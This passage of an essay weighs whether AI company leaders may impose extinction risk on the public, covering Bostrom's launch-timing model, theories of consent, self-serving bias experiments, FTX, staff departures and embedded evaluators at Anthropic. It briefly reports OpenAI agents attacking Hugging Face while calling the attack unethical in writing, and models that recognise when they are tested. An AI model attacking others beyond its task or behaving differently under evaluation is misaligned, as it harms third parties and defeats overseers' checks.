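In his September 2026 essay, Amodei gives a personal reason for urgency. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. But Amodei also asks the industry to slow down, so he evidently doesn't think the harm from delay is decisive.

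Andreessen, the accelerationist investor, thinks the benefits can outweigh the risks. He calls deaths that AI could have prevented if nobody had held it back "a form of murder". Fortune (2023) asked in reply about the lives that AI could end. Andreessen's standard would also count it as murder when a regulator holds back an untested drug that later turns out to work.

Still, delay also does harm. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, according to Nick Bostrom (2026) in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. A one-year delay moves every later cure back by a year, so if AI would eventually prevent half of all deaths, the delay would lead to about 31 million more deaths, however slowly the first cures arrive. But each percentage point of risk that AI kills all 8 billion of us amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A one-year delay would therefore prevent more expected deaths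 than it causes if it lowered that risk by at least about 0.4 percentage points.

### How large the companies' leaders think the risk is

In October 2023 Amodei put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 percent. In September 2025 he gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". Elon Musk, who founded xAI, said in March 2024 that he would probably agree with an estimate of 10 or 20 percent. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind declined to give a number in July 2025 but called the risk "definitely non-zero". Carlsmith gave his double-digit estimate in November 2025, just before he started at Anthropic.

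These numbers are opinions, and they don't all refer to the same event. Some may include disasters that most people would survive. They are better evidence of what the leaders believe they are doing than of how dangerous AI is.

In 2023 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed that each of us has a "Faust parameter", the highest risk of extinction we would accept in return for advanced AI. His own was 2 percent. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 percent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

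### If future generations count

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that every second of delay in settling the galaxies around us loses more than ten trillion potential lives, even on his most cautious assumptions. He still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of what is possible, while extinction loses all of it. Since one percent of a billion years is 10 million years, he reckoned that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years.

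The argument depends on counting people who will never exist if we go extinct. On a person-affecting view, we have duties mainly to people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone with this view has to balance safety against speed, because people alive today may die before the benefits arrive.

### If only people now alive count

Bostrom works out that second case in his 2026 paper. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it at once would then lengthen the average life as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97 percent, since 3 percent of 1,400 is about 40. If it added only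 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

This compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom also models the more realistic question of how long to wait. Suppose launching today carries a 20 percent risk of killing everyone, and safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year. Waiting a year raises the chance of a successful launch from 80 to 82 percent. But 2.5 percent of people die each year in the model, so a person's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is just under 80 percent, and a full year's wait gains nothing. The best wait is about eight months.

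Rearranged, his formula says to launch once the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r* + *d*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40) and *m*₁ is the rate with it (1/1,400). Safety work shrinks the risk at rate *r*, which is about 0.105 if the risk falls 10 percent a year. The discount rate, *d*, is how much less we value a year of life for each year we wait for it.

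Every case below starts from a 20 percent risk, which falls by 10 percent a year unless the row gives another rate:

| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People now alive, no discounting | 8 months | 18.6% |
| People now alive, 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 15.1% |
| People now alive, no discounting, risk falls only 1% a year | None | 20% |
| People now alive, no discounting, risk halves every year | 2.6 years | 3.4% |
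| People now alive, no discounting, today's actual death rate | About 11 years | 6% |
| Future generations too, no other threat to humanity | About 160 years | 1 in 100 million |
| Future generations too, 0.1% yearly chance of another cause of extinction | About 29 years | 0.9% |

The waits in the first four rows match those in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The last two rows use the goal from Bostrom's 2003 paper instead, with no discounting and a possible future of a billion years. The last row also assumes superintelligence would remove the other threats.

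Discounting can matter more than the table suggests. For a 50 percent risk that falls by only 1 percent a year, a 3 percent discount rate changes the answer from launching at once to waiting 29 years, because it shrinks the value of the extra centuries. But discounting also makes people impatient for a better life. If life after superintelligence would be twice as good, the answer for the case in the second row, at the same rate, goes back to launching at once.

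The fifth row shows a serious weakness in the model. Bostrom gives everyone the same 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, which produces the right average of 40 remaining years. But most people's risk of death is low until late in life, so the model implies 200 million deaths a year, more than three times his own figure of 170,000 a day. With today's actual death rate of just under 0.8 percent, the best wait rises from eight months to about 11 years (somewhat less as the population ages). So even someone who cares only about people now alive has good reason to wait for years, if safety research keeps making progress.

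The model also counts only extinction as failure. It leaves out futures in which people survive but an AI system or a dictator controls them. Including these would lower the benefit of launching early.

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, summarised Bostrom's paper in *Import AI 445* under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it" (Clark, 2026). The heading goes further than Bostrom, who writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Bostrom worries that governments might pause too early, or exempt military projects and so shift AI into military control. He advises moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready for a short pause before full deployment, when researchers can study the finished system. In his models this pause often lasts months or a few years, far longer than the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted.

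*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) reached a similar result from simpler assumptions. In its model, accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole, but people who care mainly about their own survival should accept an even higher risk. How fast to deploy AGI therefore depends on whose interests the decision-maker counts, and at present a few companies decide for everyone.

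### Why a favourable sum may not be enough

The comparison with surgery shows that adding up benefits and risks leaves out consent. A surgeon may know that an operation would lengthen a patient's life, but still can't perform it if the patient refuses. Häggström makes the same point with a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers first, whereas Sam Altman, Häggström notes, has asked hardly any of the 8 billion people whose lives a new model might endanger.

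Requiring consent for every risk would be absurd, though, since nobody could drive or light a stove. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harming someone still violates that person's rights. One of his answers was to allow some risky activities if those who take part compensate the people they harm. That can work for car accidents, but not for extinction, which would leave nobody to pay or be paid.

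T. M. Scanlon compares individual complaints instead of adding up gains and losses. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argues that an act is permissible only if nobody could reasonably reject the principles that allow it. On his view, a low probability of harm does not weaken the victim's complaint, but it does affect how much care whoever imposes the risk must take. A healthy 25-year-old could reasonably reject a principle that let a company launch at an 18.6 percent risk when about ten more years of safety work would have cut it to 6 percent.

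A dying patient also has a complaint against a rule that makes everyone wait for perfect safety. But most of us think killing someone is worse than failing to cure them, so the 25-year-old has the stronger complaint, at least while waiting still makes a large difference. Scanlon's approach doesn't determine when a company should launch, but it makes haste hard to defend when the company could have taken more care.

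The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson begins with a right not to have other people expose us to risk. He allows exceptions within a fair system of risk-taking that works to each person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but they all gain from using the roads. Advanced AI doesn't fit this pattern well, because a few companies create the risk and nobody has agreed on how to share the gains.

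Hansson also saw why we can't simply extend informed consent from medicine to large projects. Giving everyone a veto would let one person stop any project, but an arrangement without vetoes, in the words Häggström quotes, "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström concludes that AI companies need collective, democratic consent instead. That is a reasonable substitute and roughly how we handle other dangerous technologies.

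### Vaccines, aircraft and nuclear power

An airline doesn't need the permission of each person it flies over, because a public body has decided how safe its aircraft must be. American regulators expect any failure that would destroy an airliner to have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per hour of flight. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to nearby residents' existing risk of sudden accidental death.

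Vaccines are a closer comparison, because they also save lives. In 1999 the maker of the first American rotavirus vaccine withdrew it after it caused a dangerous bowel blockage in roughly one infant in 10,000. Rotavirus was then killing hundreds of thousands of children a year in poorer countries, where the vaccine might have done far more good than harm. So caution can lead to deaths, as Andreessen says. But health officials in each country could weigh those deaths against the vaccine's risks, most parents could decide for their own child, and an American fund compensates people injured by vaccines.

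An AI company could correctly object that nobody can calculate the risk of superintelligence the way engineers calculate the risk of engine failure, but that uncertainty is a poor reason to accept a risk of 10 or 25 percent. A better objection is that regulators sometimes go too far. Amodei lists nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators among the technologies that regulation or misplaced fear has held back. Such overreach is a reason to set sensible limits rather than let each company set its own.

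### Whether everyone would agree if asked

Defenders of the companies can reply that the companies don't need to ask for consent, because everyone would gain. Andreessen cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 percent of its economic value, with the rest going to society. We also accept presumed consent in some cases, as when a doctor operates on an unconscious stranger.

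But the doctor presumes consent because the stranger can't answer, whereas most people can say what they think about AI. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to take the risk. He also complains that Bostrom's 2026 paper has nothing about consent.

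People's interests also differ. Bostrom acknowledges that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner. If safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, his formula implies that a person with 10 years left to live should accept any risk below 48 percent immediately. A person with 60 years left who faces a 20 percent risk should wait four years, and neither person can consent for the other.

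The gains may also be unevenly spread. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) reports Amodei's prediction that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Amodei wants governments to tax and redistribute the profits, but they have not agreed to do so. Even people who want the cures and the wealth may prefer to wait for safer AI.

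### The Statement on Superintelligence and public opinion

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers will keep it safe and under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. The signers include AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, political strategist Steve Bannon, and several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

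Carlsmith supports a well-designed global ban but hesitated to sign because of the second condition, which concerns public support. He wanted to think through how much support a safe technology should need beyond what ordinary democratic decisions require. His worry is fair, since we don't usually hold a referendum before a company builds something safe. The condition is easier to defend while the technology is dangerous, or if the technology would transform everyone's life even when it works.

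The institute released the statement with a survey of 2,000 American adults, in which 64 percent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. Only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns on this issue, and a question that also mentioned cures for cancer might have produced a different result. The local votes against data centers in November 2026 were real decisions by voters, but they were more about electricity, water and noise than extinction.

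A poll can disprove the claim that everyone would agree, and bad wording alone is unlikely to reduce near-universal support to 5 percent. But a poll can't establish consent. Respondents answer in seconds and bear no responsibility for the result, and 2,000 Americans can't consent for children or for the rest of the world. The same limits would apply if a poll favoured the companies.

### Whether governments have already consented

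The companies' best reply is that voters have representatives, and no democratic government has forbidden the work. If democratic consent is what matters, the companies arguably already have it. Politicians have heard the warnings since at least 2023, when Amodei testified to the US Senate and lab leaders signed the statement on extinction. The European Union and California have passed laws that regulate the development of advanced AI without banning it.

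This argument has some force in the European Union, where legislators debated AI at length and chose which uses to prohibit. It has less in the United States, where most of the leading labs are, because Congress has passed no law that sets an acceptable level of risk for frontier AI, and inaction isn't permission. An airline could not claim public approval for an unsafe aircraft just because legislators had not yet created an aviation regulator. The AI companies have also lobbied over what such laws should say.

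Even a deliberate decision by one government would leave most of the people at risk without a vote. When the United States tested the first atomic bomb in 1945, its physicists thought the explosion was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere but had not completely ruled it out. Officials went ahead without asking the rest of the world. Carlsmith thinks no private company should be able to impose a risk like this on everyone alive and, ideally, no single government should either.

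Amodei agrees that society "must have a say in how this technology is used", and counts time for public debate among the benefits of slowing down. But a say in how AI is used doesn't let society decide whether companies build it. His November proposal for a law that lets the government block unsafe models would go further. If Congress passed it, American voters' representatives would at least have decided how much danger to accept.

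## Whether those who profit can judge their own case

Until a government decides how much danger from AI is acceptable, the heads of a few companies decide it for everyone. Premise 6 of the scaling argument is that the people who decide can judge the other premises reliably. But those premises depend on guesses about how likely a catastrophe is, how much a new competitor makes its rivals hurry, and how long a lead will last. Even if they are honest, people may favor the guesses that would make them rich or powerful.

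### Rules for people who favour themselves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks this bias is a reason to obey rules even when breaking them seems best. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he argues that humans run on "corrupted hardware" because evolution favoured people who sincerely believed they were taking power for the good of their tribe, but then used it for themselves. He therefore treats a person's belief that it would be right to seize power as weak evidence that it would be.

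His remedy is a rule that sounds paradoxical: for the good of the tribe, don't cheat to seize power, even when doing so would benefit the tribe. It would be useless to exempt cases where cheating really helps, because everyone tempted to cheat would think their own case qualified.

As an invented example, suppose a leader considers 1,000 exceptions to a rule, and only 50 would do good. The leader recognises 45 of those, but self-interest also makes 190 of the 950 bad ones look good. Only 19 percent of the 235 exceptions that seem justified actually are. The leader would do better never to make an exception, unless a good one helps more than about four times as much as a bad one hurts. An outsider with nothing to gain, who recognised the same 45 good exceptions but mistook only 19 bad ones for good, would be right about 70 percent of the exceptions that seemed justified.

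Rule consequentialists also defend rules by their results, but they think breaking the best rules is wrong in itself. For Yudkowsky, the rule only corrects a defect in the person following it. The philosopher R. M. Hare similarly thought that an "archangel" with perfect knowledge and no bias could judge each act by its consequences, while the rest of us should usually stick to good rules. A biased person can't tell when breaking a rule would do more good, which answers critics who ask why anyone should follow the rule in those cases.

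Yudkowsky exempts well-designed AI, which he thinks would have no inborn tendency to be corrupted by power. That exemption should not extend to today's models, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while acknowledging in writing that the attack was unethical.

Rules can also be an excuse for doing nothing. Glover worried similarly about people who care more about their own moral purity than about those who get hurt. Yudkowsky sees that bias can also run in this direction, and imagines minds that overestimate the harm they do whenever they benefit themselves. They would need the opposite rule, that "the ends do not prohibit the means", or they would refuse to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen.

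So the right rule depends on how a person's judgement is biased. The head of an AI company gains money, fame and influence by building, and therefore needs rules that restrain building. Yudkowsky's examples are rules against cheating and murder, which selling a chatbot doesn't break, so his argument doesn't show that the whole business is wrong. It applies best when a company makes an exception to its own rules, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause.

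### Experiments on self-serving judgement

The evolutionary story is speculative, but the argument depends only on the bias itself, for which there is good experimental evidence. In 1995 the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, with two colleagues, gave pairs of students the same file on a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One student played the injured rider, who wanted $100,000, and the other played the driver. Before they negotiated, each privately guessed what a judge would award, with a small bonus for accuracy. Some students learned their role before reading the file, and others afterwards.

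In a follow-up, some of the students first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. The gap below is how much more the riders expected than the drivers:

| What the students did | Gap between the two guesses | Pairs that failed to settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned their role before reading | $18,555 | 28% |
| Learned their role after reading | $6,936 | 6% |
| Follow-up: no list | $21,783 | 35% |
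| Follow-up: listed weaknesses in their own case | $4,674 | 4% |

These students had held their roles for less than an hour and earned money for being accurate, yet the role still changed how they read the evidence. Lab leaders have far more at stake and have spent years reading evidence about AI risk while in their role. We can't infer the size of the effect among lab leaders from its size among students, but the remedy is easy enough to try. Before each major release, a lab could have its senior staff write the best case against it.

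Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, Loewenstein and Don Moore, students guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. The advisers suggested $16.48 on average if they earned more when the student's guess was accurate, and $20.16 if they earned more when it was high. When advisers with the second incentive knew that the students had been told about it, their suggestions averaged $24.16. The students discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the increase. A lab that is open about its commercial pressures still needs someone else to check its conclusions.

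The labs' history fits the same pattern. OpenAI's founders worried about Google, Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI's leaders, and Elon Musk later distrusted OpenAI enough to start xAI. Each group concluded that the world would be safer with its own company at the frontier. At most one lab can be the most careful, so most of the people who believe their own lab is the most careful must be wrong.

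### FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was a major donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. When FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money in November 2022, about $8 billion was missing because his trading firm, Alameda Research, had been spending their deposits. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

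Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and didn't think utilitarianism could justify rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal". She was cooperating with prosecutors, and he told a journalist after the collapse that much of his talk about ethics had been a front, so it is unclear whether the good he said he wanted to do motivated the fraud or only made him look good. Either way, a firm rule against touching customers' money would have prevented the fraud. Within days of the collapse, Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, wrote that fraud in the service of effective altruism was unacceptable, and cited Yudkowsky's essay.

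FTX also shows why a good outcome doesn't prove good judgement. It had invested $500 million in Anthropic, and the managers of its bankruptcy sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which helped to repay customers. The judge compared Bankman-Fried to a thief who bets stolen money in Las Vegas and wins, and gave him no credit for this.

The AI companies differ from FTX in the most important respect, because they sell a real product and warn the public that it may be dangerous, and no court has found that they stole their customers' money. Anthropic's pirated library is the closest parallel, but it is much less serious. Like FTX, the AI companies have a few leaders who believe an enormous future good depends on their own success, and whom hardly anyone can overrule. But the companies' most disputed decisions, such as how fast to scale, break no rule as plain as "don't steal". FTX is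 a good warning against making exceptions to rules for a grand end, but it isn't evidence that the AI companies are frauds.

### Why Carlsmith joined Anthropic

Employees judge their own case too. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that Anthropic has a serious chance of causing or contributing to human extinction, and that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He joined Anthropic anyway, to help design Claude's character and the principles it should follow, because he thought this might be the best way for him to help.

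He has two defences. One is that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a frontier lab can study dangerous behaviour in its models, set an example and support regulation. He says he is less sure of this than he would like to be, and he is wary of any case that relies on Anthropic making crippling commercial sacrifices.

Carlsmith's other defence would hold even if Anthropic did more harm than good. Someone who joins a harmful institution should expect by default to strengthen whatever it does, but a particular job can have the opposite effect. An accountant at a tobacco company helps it sell cigarettes, for example, but a chemist there who publishes evidence of their dangers may hurt sales. He adds that a useful job might still be wrong to take for reasons other than its results. On this point he relies on an intuition that some of the safety researchers he knows at AI companies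 are acting rightly.

The distinction is sound but easy to abuse. Safety work can also make a model more pleasant to use, and a respected researcher's presence reassures customers and recruits. Carlsmith tried to limit that effect by publishing his doubts before he started. He and Anthropic also agreed that he needs its approval only for writing about his work there, and he said he would leave if he came to think joining was a mistake.

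### The argument over equity

Several people publicly asked Carlsmith why he was willing to take shares in Anthropic. One argued that someone who might have to advise against releasing a model shouldn't lose a fortune by doing so. Anthropic's employees now hold an average of about $44 million in shares, so a safety decision that cut the share price by 10 percent would cost the average employee about $4.4 million.

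An Anthropic employee who owns shares replied that their value had never noticeably influenced his advice, and that colleagues' opinions and the fear of losing a good job probably biased him more. Another commenter objected that not noticing a bias is poor evidence of not having one. The objection is right, given the experiments, but the employee is also right about colleagues, so giving up equity would remove only one source of bias.

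Carlsmith decided to accept the shares for now and keep reconsidering. He wanted money to give away, but also security and freedom for himself and his family. He raised the possibility of paying safety staff entirely in cash. To keep these jobs attractive, the company would have to pay them as much in cash as other researchers earn in salary and shares combined.

Pledging shares to charity reduces the conflict of interest less than it seems to. According to one employee, Anthropic matches early employees' donations of up to half their equity three to one. Someone who donates $10 million in shares therefore directs $40 million to charity, and if the share price falls by 10 percent, the charities lose $4 million. A generous employee may feel a duty to keep the price up, and that duty could be harder to resist than greed.

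### Why Coxon resigned

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He gave up his Anthropic equity when he resigned in early September 2026, two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still held equity in OpenAI.

An Anthropic researcher who resigned wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that the researcher thought OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He told Axios that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify pushing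 ahead.

Coxon also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. He complained instead that a company under pressure to race will eventually cut corners. So his resignation is good evidence that he meant what he said, but weak evidence of how Anthropic behaves.

The replies from colleagues who stayed are more informative. Hubinger, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed publicly that staff believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. He said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to develop one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried, and that companies keep building because they face commercial pressure and fear less responsible rivals. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had signed a letter asking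 for ways to slow automated AI development.

Coxon and Carlsmith agree on nearly all the facts about the danger but disagree about whether a worried person can do more good inside an AI company. Both acted sincerely, so sincerity can't settle the question. Coxon asked other researchers whether to keep their heads down "because ‘it’s happening anyway’" or call for different conditions. Hubinger and Marks showed that an employee can call for different conditions without resigning.

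### Costly choices and binding commitments

Outsiders can see what a company gives up, even if they can't know what its leaders are thinking. Amodei's list of costly choices shows that Anthropic will forgo some sales, but it doesn't show that the company will slow its research when slowing down matters most.

A binding commitment is better because the company makes it before it knows what it will have to give up to keep it. The commitment has to name the evidence that triggers it and let someone else decide whether that evidence has appeared. Holden Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, told Robert Wiblin in 2025 that he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In unclear cases, he would ask what a pause could achieve, and he didn't think he could draw a line in advance. His answer is honest, but most cases will be unclear, so it leaves the most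 important decisions to people who profit from continuing. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can overrule them only through the directors it appoints.

### What embedded evaluators can see

Independent evaluators could supply some of the missing outside judgement. They used to test mainly finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Pre-release tests also come too late if a company is already using a dangerous model internally, and some models recognise when they are being tested. Apollo wants to become an embedded evaluator, but its argument about the attack is correct.

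When Amodei promised in September to embed outside evaluators, he compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Anthropic began with six people from METR in October. They have company computers and desks, and can use internal systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and says evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially.

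METR's study of research speed at Anthropic shows how useful such access is. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power and AI use. Anthropic let METR use its models for free but did not pay it.

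This access revealed a small but telling difference between what Anthropic published and what it wrote privately. In August the company said publicly that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

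The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that could compress two years of progress into one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's wording was defensible, and nothing suggests that anyone lied. But the company described closely balanced evidence in the way that suited its interests, much as the students did with the lawsuit.

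### What they can publish and stop

According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but it can require METR to remove sensitive details (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). METR was free to disclose the heavy cuts to its study of research speed, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it especially important for outsiders to see it.

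In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, argues that conclusions aren't enough because companies' safety claims are currently too vague for anyone to verify. She says evaluators should mostly produce new evidence and publish it, so that other labs could copy methods that work and outside scientists could check whether the evaluators had been too friendly to the companies. Companies have a fair reason to hide details that would help competitors go faster, but if a company decides which details qualify, it is again judging its own case.

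Critics also doubt METR's independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No". He points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. He argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR relies on donations, and it promises to disclose conflicts that it can't remove (METR). It publicly contradicted Anthropic in May, when it found that one of the company's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion and said it expected Anthropic to revise it (METR, 2026).

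Accenture is a weaker choice of evaluator because it earns money by helping clients use AI. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) admits that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund their work.

Who pays an auditor matters a great deal. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally choose and pay the auditors who measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in a randomised experiment with 473 plants, published in 2013. About half the plants were given randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and faced random checks. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the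 limit on particulates, but 59 percent actually did. The new rules made auditors 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution. METR avoids the payment problem, but Anthropic still chose it and can end its access.

Rost uses a standard account of accountability, which requires that outsiders can see what an organisation does, make it justify itself, and impose consequences. METR can now see a great deal, and its published reviews put some pressure on Anthropic to explain itself. But METR can't impose consequences, since Anthropic may release a model despite METR's warning. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if its findings have little influence on real decisions.

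### What only law can add

Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors fails on this last condition. A bank can't remove its supervisors, and regulators can order it to change what it does. A law could give evaluators a right of access to AI companies, assign them to companies at random and pay them from a levy on the industry. It could also protect employees who speak to evaluators, since some may hesitate after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Amodei's November outline would supply the missing consequences by letting the government block a model.

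Officials' pay doesn't rise with Anthropic's share price, though they have biases and companies lobby them. The United States has already applied this reasoning to company accounts. After the Enron and WorldCom frauds, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies, funded it mainly through fees on those companies, and barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Anthropic's accounts have been subject to that system since November. But the evaluators who judge whether its models could cause a catastrophe still work on terms that Anthropic agreed to and can withdraw.
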